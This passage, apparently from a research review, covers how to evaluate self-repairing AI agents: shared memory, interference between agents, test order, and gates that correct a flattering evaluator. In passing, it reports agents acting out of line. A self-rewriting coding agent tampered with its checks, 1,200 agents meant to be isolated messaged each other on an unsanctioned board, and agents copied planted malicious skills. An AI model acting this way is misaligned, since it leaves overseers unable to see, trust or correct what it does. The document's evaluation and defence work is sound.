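| 1. Supervised | Carry out a repair after a person approves it |
| 2. Monitored | Carry out a repair that a person reviews afterwards |
| 3. Autonomous | Repair approved kinds of incident without a person |
| 4. Self-improving | Refine its own procedures in the light of results |

To move up a level, the agents must meet set thresholds for a minimum period on every measure, including success rate, unnecessary repairs, rollbacks and how often people override them. If too many repairs fail for one kind of incident, the system automatically lowers the agents' authority for that kind. If failures rise across all kinds of incident, it can return all the agents to giving advice.

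Malik reports that the agents resolved over 90% of well-understood failures without human help, that fewer than 5% of repairs were unnecessary, and that none of the unnecessary repairs affected customers. He doesn't give the number of incidents, the thresholds or the length of the trial. Without the number of incidents, the lack of reported harm is hard to interpret. No harm in 300 repairs would be compatible with a true rate of harm of up to about 1%, and no harm in 30,000 with up to about 0.01%.

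These figures also concern repairs to the network, not to the agents. The closest thing to self-modification is that the system uses results and human feedback to update the written procedures its planning and execution agents follow. These procedures are therefore a form of shared memory. Malik describes the updates and level 4 but gives no separate results for either. Level 4 also raises a problem for promotion by track record. An agent earns its authority using its old procedures, so if it then rewrites one, its record no longer describes what it will do.

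### Rates, causes and unreported failures

One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. Estimating how often it happens requires knowing how many times it could have happened, and field reports rarely include that number. Shapira and colleagues found at least ten significant security breaches, but they did not document every failed attempt or try to estimate a failure rate. Their report therefore can't distinguish, for example, ten breaches in 20 attempts from ten in 2,000.

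Causes are also hard to establish, because several things change at once. During the same study, the researchers upgraded OpenClaw and often restarted failed jobs by hand. If an agent behaved differently in the second week, the reason could have been its memory, the new software or the people talking to it. To separate these causes, researchers would need to run the same agent with and without the change, as in many of the controlled experiments.

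Many failures are never reported. Companies choose what they publish, and nobody can report an error such as a wrong currency until somebody notices it. Self-repair makes this worse by hiding the failures it fixes. *What Are Self-Healing Agents?*, from the monitoring software vendor Arize, warns that the success rate can hold steady while the underlying failure rate triples. Suppose an agent gets three independent attempts at a call, and each attempt's chance of failure rises from 10% to 30%. The share of calls that eventually succeed falls only from 99.9% to 97.3%, while the average number of attempts per call rises from 1.11 to 1.39. Arize therefore advises operators to record every recovery and to set alarms on both the recovery rate and the failure rate.

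### Who should approve a lasting repair

Practitioners disagree about how far an agent may go in repairing itself without human involvement. Arize takes the strictest position, limiting repairs during a run to "known, testable recovery paths" and calling anything that rewrites the agent's behaviour beyond them "an unreviewed change". It still allows an agent to rewrite its prompt for the current run. Arize's best argument is that rescuing one unusual request does not show that a change will help with the next thousand. It accepts lasting changes if they first pass an offline comparison and a promotion gate. Arize sells tools for evaluating agents, so it has a commercial interest in this advice.

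Other vendors let the system prepare a lasting repair but require a person to approve it. Airtop, which sells agents that automate work on websites, states in its documentation that it investigates failed automatic runs, prepares a repaired draft and tests it. The live agent doesn't change until the user deploys the draft. By default, Airtop also disables an agent after three failed runs in a row, because a broken agent could keep emailing wrong details or filling a spreadsheet with bad data.

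A test can show that a repaired program runs, but the user knows what it was supposed to do. This is the strongest reason for human approval, and the Wactorz demonstration illustrates it. However, approval takes time, and a hurried user may approve a draft without understanding it. Airtop's trigger also misses some problems. An agent that completes its task wrongly may never count as failed, and one that keeps failing twice and then succeeding once will never reach three failures in a row. Airtop's documentation does not report how many drafts work or how many users deploy them.

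A third approach lets a change take effect automatically once it has passed a gate. Wactorz offers this for trained models, though an operator can choose to confirm each replacement, and Malik's level 4 would let agents refine their own procedures. The main argument is speed. Malik points out that a network failure can spread within seconds, while people take minutes or hours to investigate. This approach depends entirely on the quality of the gate. In Tayebati and colleagues' experiments, most promoted rules had passed only a test that could not detect side effects.

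Whether to repair a system automatically or wait for a person depends largely on how much harm the delay would do. Suppose an intake agent breaks on a Friday evening, and 400 invoices arrive before anyone returns on Monday. Delaying those invoices by a weekend usually does little harm, but an automatic repair that assumes euros might send 20 payments in the wrong currency. For a spreading network failure, a weekend's delay would be far worse than most mistaken repairs, provided the system can restore the old configuration.

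### Guidance from AWS and OWASP

*AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), covers a narrow form of self-repair. It advises developers to classify failures before retrying and to limit retries within each run and across all runs. For example, the limit across runs would keep a backlog of invoices from flooding a slow database with retries. The system should switch to a fallback or ask a person when retries run out, and log every recovery.

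AWS also recommends specific repairs for common failures, such as refining the prompt when the model's output fails a check. It doesn't specify whether the refined prompt may persist, which practitioners dispute. AWS has a commercial interest in the guidance, which recommends Amazon's own products for several of the steps.

OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common security risks, published its first list for agents in December 2025, according to security vendor Cycode's guide *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. One of the ten entries is memory and context poisoning. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of that entry describes the core issue as an agent that keeps untrusted input and carries it forward.

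Security vendors recommend similar defences. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* recommends checking what agents write to memory, separating the memories of different users and customers, scoring entries by their origin, letting unverified entries decay, and having people review high-risk retrievals. Aikido also recommends tracking where entries came from and letting suspicious ones expire.

These defences target attackers, but an expiry date would also limit the effect of honest mistakes such as "assume euros". If the shared rule in the earlier calculation had expired after three days instead of lasting ten, the expected number of bad decisions would have fallen from 300 to 90, assuming no agent renewed the rule or derived another from it. However, useful entries would also expire unless somebody verified them.

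Separating agents' memories protects only the stores an operator knows about. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Shared state can therefore arise without anyone designing it, although this case did not involve self-repair.

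## How the scope of a change affects evaluation

A test of a self-repair has to cover everything the repair can affect. Suppose the intake agent, which gets 70% of its tasks right, writes a new rule into shared memory and improves to 80%. The payment and reporting agents read the same rule, and each falls from 90% to 82%. A test of the intake agent alone would show a gain of 10 points, but the average success rate of the three agents falls from 83.3% to 81.3%.

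If each agent handles 200 tasks a day, the intake agent gets 20 more of them right and the other two together get 32 more wrong. The same rule could be worthwhile with a different workload. If the intake agent handled 600 tasks a day and the others 100 each, the company would gain 60 correct results and lose 16. An evaluation should therefore report each agent's result and number of tasks, because readers can't tell from the average alone which agents improved and which got worse. It should also include how much harm a mistake by each agent does, because a wrong payment usually does more harm than a blank field.

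A small test can easily miss the readers' losses. With 50 test tasks before the change and 50 after, a fall of 8 points is barely larger than its standard error of 7. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 290 tasks before and 290 after for each reader.

### What to measure at each scope

| Scope | Did the repair work? | Did it do harm? | When can measurement stop? |
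|---|---|---|---|
| Retry only | Did the call succeed? | How many times did the action take effect? | When the receiving system's records are final |
| Task state | Did the task end correctly? | What did later steps and other agents do with the repaired record? | When the task and its outside effects are complete |
| Configuration | Did the agent stop making the mistake? | Which protected cases and new tasks got worse? | After many later tasks |
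| Shared memory | Did the agent that wrote the entry stop making the mistake? | How did every reader's results change, and what did readers derive from the entry? | After the readers have used the entry and written entries of their own |

If the payment agent retries a transfer because it lost the first confirmation, it can pay twice while its own log contains one failure and one success. An evaluator can test for this with a simulated bank that makes the transfer but withholds the confirmation, and then count the transfers at the bank rather than rely on the agent's log. Even if 100 such tests produce no double payment, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

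When an agent changes task state, a test that checks only the final record can miss a payment made before the intake agent corrected the currency. The evaluator needs to know when the agent made each change and who read the record between changes.

Testing a configuration change requires both protected cases and new tasks. Tayebati and colleagues' gate detected 211 rules that fixed the failure they were meant to fix but damaged a protected case. New tasks can reveal damage that the protected cases don't cover. If other agents use the changed agent's output, as the payment agent does, the evaluator should test them too.

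### Whether the failure led to the repair

An agent's score can rise after a self-repair even if the failure it was meant to fix had no influence on the edit. The edit might have been generally useful, or the system might have tried many edits and kept those that scored well by chance. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) tests whether the failure matters by picking one of the agent's failures at random and showing it to the model that edits the agent. If the choice of failure makes no difference, the edited agent should fix that failure about as often as it fixes the others.

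He recommends keeping three records for every revision:

- whether it repaired the failure shown
- what share of the agent's other failures it repaired
- how many tasks the agent used to get right and now gets wrong

Suppose the intake agent gets 80 of 100 test invoices right. It sees one of its 20 failures and revises its instructions. The new version gets that invoice right, along with 4 of the other 19 failures, but it gets 6 of the original 80 wrong. The revision fixes the failure the agent saw but lowers its score from 80 to 79.

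The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting coding agent whose developers reported tampering, has public logs and chooses at random which failure to show for each revision. Of 145 usable revisions, 12 repaired the failure shown. If the choice of failure made no difference, the expected number would be 16.4, so the logs contain no sign that it did. The test had about a 96% chance of detecting an advantage of 10 percentage points in the repair rate, and a 72% chance of detecting one of 6. In the main run on software bugs, a typical revision repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6.

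The best score in that run still reached 50%. To see whether selection could explain this, He simulated revisions with an average effect of zero and applied the system's own rules for keeping and reusing agents. The median best score in the simulations was 51%. Selection could therefore have produced the whole rise, though the simulation doesn't prove that it did. A developer who reports only the surviving versions leaves out the evidence needed to tell whether a rise came from better revisions or from selection.

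The failures may still have been useful to the system despite this result. Its instructions were to make general improvements, and the agent that wrote the code never saw the failure itself. A revision that removes a cause shared by all the failures would fix them all equally often, so it would fail this test despite being very useful.

In controlled experiments, the failure given to a model influenced its repair. In each of 27 revisions, Qwen3-4B, a small model, received a question it had failed, along with the correct answer, and rewrote its own instructions. The new instructions fixed that question in 14 revisions (52%), compared with 27% of the model's other failures. But the model's overall score fell by 19 points on average, and only four revisions scored higher than the original instructions.

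More than half of the newly wrong answers had formatting faults, such as a missing answer line. The model had often rewritten the instruction that set the answer format and limited the length. More lenient scoring recovered about half of the loss. In a second study, by He, the model couldn't edit the format instruction, and revising sound instructions lowered scores by at most one point on average. The two studies differ in other ways, but an evaluator who wants to measure skill at the task should probably prevent the agent from changing the answer format.

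The second study also kept the target question fixed and varied the failure the model saw. Qwen3-4B repaired the target 20 points more often when it saw the failure on that question than when it saw one on another question from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant. Scores on new questions improved mainly when many failures shared a cause that an edit could remove, such as a wrong rule the experimenter had planted. This study used small models with artificial faults, and the Darwin Gödel Machine logs come from one system with older models, so either result may not hold for current agents.

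The three records also work for shared memory if the count of newly wrong tasks covers every agent that reads the memory. In the opening example, the intake agent's own records would look good, and the problem would show up only in the tasks that the other two agents started getting wrong.

### Why shared memory spoils comparisons

The usual way to test a change is to give it to some agents, withhold it from others and compare the results. This works only if the change does not affect the agents without it. Agents that read a shared store violate this condition, a problem statisticians call interference.

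Suppose 20 agents read one store and each gets 85% of its tasks right. The evaluator lets ten of them write repairs into the store and forbids the other ten to write any. All 20 can still read whatever the first ten write, so there is no untreated group:

| What the new rules do | Agents that can write repairs | Agents that can't | Apparent effect | True change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
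| Harm everyone equally | 80% | 80% | 0 | −5 |
| Help everyone equally | 90% | 90% | 0 | +5 |
| Help their authors and harm the others | 88% | 80% | +8 | −1 |

In the last row, the comparison makes a small loss look like a large gain. This could happen if the authors understood when their rules applied and the other readers didn't.

The simplest remedy is to give each group its own copy of the store, made before the test begins. The copies must stay separate, and so must other things that agents can read or change, such as the company ledger. In the earlier example of the blank currency fields, the intake agent's private rule changed the payment agent's behaviour through the records alone.

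If agents work in teams, the evaluator should assign whole teams at random, each with its own store and files. This keeps both groups intact but leaves fewer independent observations. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, warns against treating tasks that share state as independent, because the results then look more certain than they are. A standard approximation divides the number of tasks by

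1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of tasks per team and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between teams. With 20 teams, 300 tasks per team and a ρ of 0.05, the divisor is about 16, so 6,000 tasks carry as much information as about 376 independent ones.

The number of teams also limits how strong the evidence can be. There are only 20 ways to divide six teams into two groups of three. Even if every team with self-repair did better than every team without it, random assignment alone would produce that outcome one time in 20. With four teams in each group, the figure is one in 70.

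A company with only one team can alternate weeks with and without self-repair. It must reset the store to the same starting state before each week, or the rules from one week will carry over into the next.

### Task order and repeated runs

Even with private memory, an early accident can influence the rest of a run. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (a separate study from Ye and colleagues' work on software bugs), Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of giving a web agent lasting memory. Agent Workflow Memory saves procedures from successful tasks and puts all of them in the agent's prompt. ReasoningBank also saves lessons from failures, and retrieves only the memories that seem relevant. The agents used GPT-5-mini and completed three runs in each condition.

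One accident began as a self-repair when an agent, faced with a map website that sometimes failed to load, estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. The estimate was occasionally accepted as correct, and the agent saved the method. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent later retrieved the formula, even though the website had a route planner.

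Accidents like this may explain why memory often made results less consistent. Results varied more between runs with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, and both memory methods were compared with the same baseline runs, so the count of 17 is only suggestive.

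Ye and colleagues also shuffled the tasks in two ways. These are the average success rates:

| | WebArena: Agent Workflow Memory | WebArena: ReasoningBank | VisualWebArena: Agent Workflow Memory | VisualWebArena: ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8% | 54.8% | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| Usual order | 54.1% | 56.3% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| First shuffled order | 49.1% | 49.8% | 52.4% | 56.0% |
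| Second shuffled order | 49.8% | 50.7% | 52.9% | 56.4% |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points in the usual task order was not statistically significant, and in both shuffled orders the agent did worse with it than with no memory. On VisualWebArena, which adds tasks that depend on images, ReasoningBank did slightly better than no memory in every order. The order of tasks can change whether a method appears to help, as it did on WebArena but not on VisualWebArena.

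A likely reason is that the usual order tends to put easier tasks first, so the agent can save sound lessons before it meets harder ones. Real users don't sort their requests this way. However, Ye and colleagues compare every order with a single result for the agent without memory. That agent could also be sensitive to order if one task changes a website that a later task uses. Running it in the shuffled orders would show whether it is.

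Part of the problem was that the memory writer lacked information. It recommended programming interfaces to an agent that could use only a browser, and told it to get confirmation from users who weren't there. When Ye and colleagues gave the writer the scoring criteria, reports of failed clicks and clearer instructions, success rose by 2.9 points in one shuffled order and 1.1 in the other, but the agent still did worse than it did without memory.

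Repeating runs is relatively inexpensive. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, an evaluator needs about 16 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Ye and colleagues put the cost of one run through WebArena's 812 tasks at about $25 without memory, so 32 runs would cost around $800. Adding tasks to a single run does not replace repeating it, because all the tasks in a run depend on the same accumulated memory. When agents share memory, one early accident can affect several of them at once, so they probably need more separate runs.

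### Correcting for a flattering evaluator

More runs don't help if the evaluator measures the wrong thing. Suppose the company scores the intake agent by how many records it completes. The rule "assume euros" completes every record, so the score rises whether or not the currencies are right. Lonkar proposes an admission gate that corrects for such errors. It works like this:

1. Freeze the proposed change, and only then draw new test tasks, so that nobody can have fitted the change to them.
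2. Compare the changed agent with the current one on a main goal, and require a minimum gain set in advance.
3. Compare the changed agent with a fixed reference version on protected abilities, and allow only a small loss, also set in advance.
4. On a separate sample, score the agents with both the everyday evaluator and a trusted procedure, such as asking suppliers for the currency. This shows how much the everyday evaluator exaggerates the gain.
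5. Check requirements that no score can outweigh, such as permissions, and then try the change on a small share of real work.

Comparing each change with a fixed reference version prevents a slow decline. If each new version only had to score within one point of the previous one, ten accepted changes could lower the score by ten points. The company can adopt a new reference version later, but it must first test that version against the old one and add the permitted losses together.

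To pass on the main goal, a change must satisfy

measured gain − sampling margin − highest plausible exaggeration ≥ minimum gain

If the everyday evaluator measures a gain of 15 points but overestimates it by 25, the change actually lowers performance by 10 points. The sampling margins grow with each new proposal, which keeps the chance of ever accepting a bad change below 5% if the assumptions hold.

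Lonkar tested the rule in a simulation that used random numbers in place of agents. Each of 3,000 simulated campaigns had ten proposed changes, and each change was equally likely to gain 25 points or lose 10. The rule required a gain of at least 5 points. When the evaluator exaggerated by 25 points, the rule without its correction accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 campaigns, while the full rule accepted no harmful changes. About three campaigns would contain no harmful change by chance, so the uncorrected rule failed in practically every campaign that contained one.

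This contrast follows almost directly from the chosen numbers. With an exaggeration of 25 points, a harmful change appears to gain 15 points, well above the minimum. With an exaggeration of 10 points, the same change appears to have no effect, and neither version of the rule accepted any harmful change.

The correction also makes the gate reject some improvements. With 5,000 test tasks and another 5,000 for checking the evaluator, the full rule rejected 34% of the good changes when the evaluator overstated results by 25 points, while the uncorrected rule accepted them all. With 20,000 of each, the full rule also accepted them all. Few companies have that many tasks to spare. Lonkar calculates that to be sure of accepting a change that beats the minimum by 10 points, one test of the first proposal needs 84,564 tasks and one test of the hundredth needs 231,929. An intake agent with 200 invoices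 a day would take 14 months to collect enough for the first. These are worst-case figures, and less conservative statistical methods would need fewer tasks.

The correction fails if the sample used to check the evaluator is unrepresentative, for example if the company checks only large suppliers, whose currencies are easy to guess. In another simulation, the evaluator exaggerated by 5 points in the check sample but by 25 in the real test, and the rule accepted a harmful change in all 3,000 campaigns. The guarantee also assumes independent tasks, so it doesn't apply as it stands to agents that share memory.

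### What benchmarks leave out

A developer who wants to avoid building such tests could turn to existing benchmarks, but most of them stop before recovery. Chen and colleagues sorted a selection of safety benchmarks and evaluations into 12 groups and judged which stages in the life of a stored item each group tests directly:

| Stage | Question | Groups that test it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Does the item enter the store? | 5 of 12 |
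| Movement | Does it pass into another form or place? | 3 of 12 |
| Activation | Does an agent use it? | 11 of 12 |
| Exposure | Does unsafe behaviour result? | 10 of 12 |
| Containment | Can the system stop the unsafe use? | 3 of 12 |
| Rollback | Can the system restore the earlier state? | None |
| Deletion | Is the item's influence really gone? | None |
| Challenge | Can a person dispute the item? | None |

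The grades are the surveyors' own judgements, and a group counts as testing a stage only if every study in it does. A few studies partly test rollback or deletion. Still, the pattern agrees with Ding and colleagues' survey, which found few rollback mechanisms.

Benchmarks that report only how often attacks succeed can also make different systems look alike. Chen and colleagues cite HarnessSafe, a benchmark that records how far each harmful item gets through a system. Two of the systems it tested had similar attack success rates but stopped attacks at different stages. If one system refuses to store the rule "assume euros" and another stores it but blocks the resulting payment, both prevent the wrong payment. But the second system still has the rule in memory, where another agent may find it.

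Another benchmark, EVOMAL, planted eight malicious skills and let agents write new ones while fixing software bugs. Depending on the model, the agents wrote between 31 and 64 further malicious skills by copying the planted pattern. A test that checked only whether the original eight had been removed would have missed most of the malicious skills. The measure of rollback completeness described earlier has a similar weakness.

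Passing a test immediately after a repair isn't enough either. Chen and colleagues propose that evaluators let the agents resume learning for a set number of updates and then repeat the same tests. Suppose an operator removes "assume euros" and every derived entry, and all three agents pass. If the supplier database times out again the next week, the intake agent may write the same rule again, because the clean-up didn't change the conditions that produced it. Evaluators would see this if they continued testing through the next timeout.

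Another proposed measure, the safe promotion rate, tracks how safely a system widens the scope of its changes. It is the share of promotions, such as a private note becoming a shared rule, that meet the stated safety conditions. If a system promotes 40 entries and 30 meet the conditions, the rate is 75%. Evaluators must also report how many of the other ten failed and how many could not be assessed. Neither this measure nor the proposed test after resumed learning is an established standard.

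### What a report should state about scope

An evaluation of a plain retry can be brief, but it should confirm that the repair left no lasting change and say how many times each outside action took effect. For a lasting change, readers need at least the following information, illustrated here with an imaginary test at the invoice company.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Where the repair could write, and where it did | It could write to shared memory and wrote one rule there |
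| Which agents read the change or relied on its results | The payment and reporting agents read the rule and used the intake agent's records |
| How long the change lasted, and how long measurement continued | 10 days and 30 days |
| Each agent's result before and after | Intake 70% to 80%, payment and reporting 90% to 82% |
| How many tasks each agent newly got wrong | Intake 12, payment 31, reporting 29 |
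| What kept the comparison group separate | Ten teams with self-repair and ten without, each with its own store and files |
| How many runs and task orders the test included | Three shuffled orders with five runs each |
| How many changes the system proposed, and how many it kept | 40 proposed, 12 kept |
| What scored the results, and what checked the scores | A program checked that records were complete, and suppliers confirmed 300 currencies |
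| What the testers undid, and when they tested again | They removed the rule and four derived notes, and tested at once and after another week of work |
| What they could not inspect | The logs and one agent's private notes |

If the testers don't know which agents can read a store, they should say so, because their results then cover only the agents they found.
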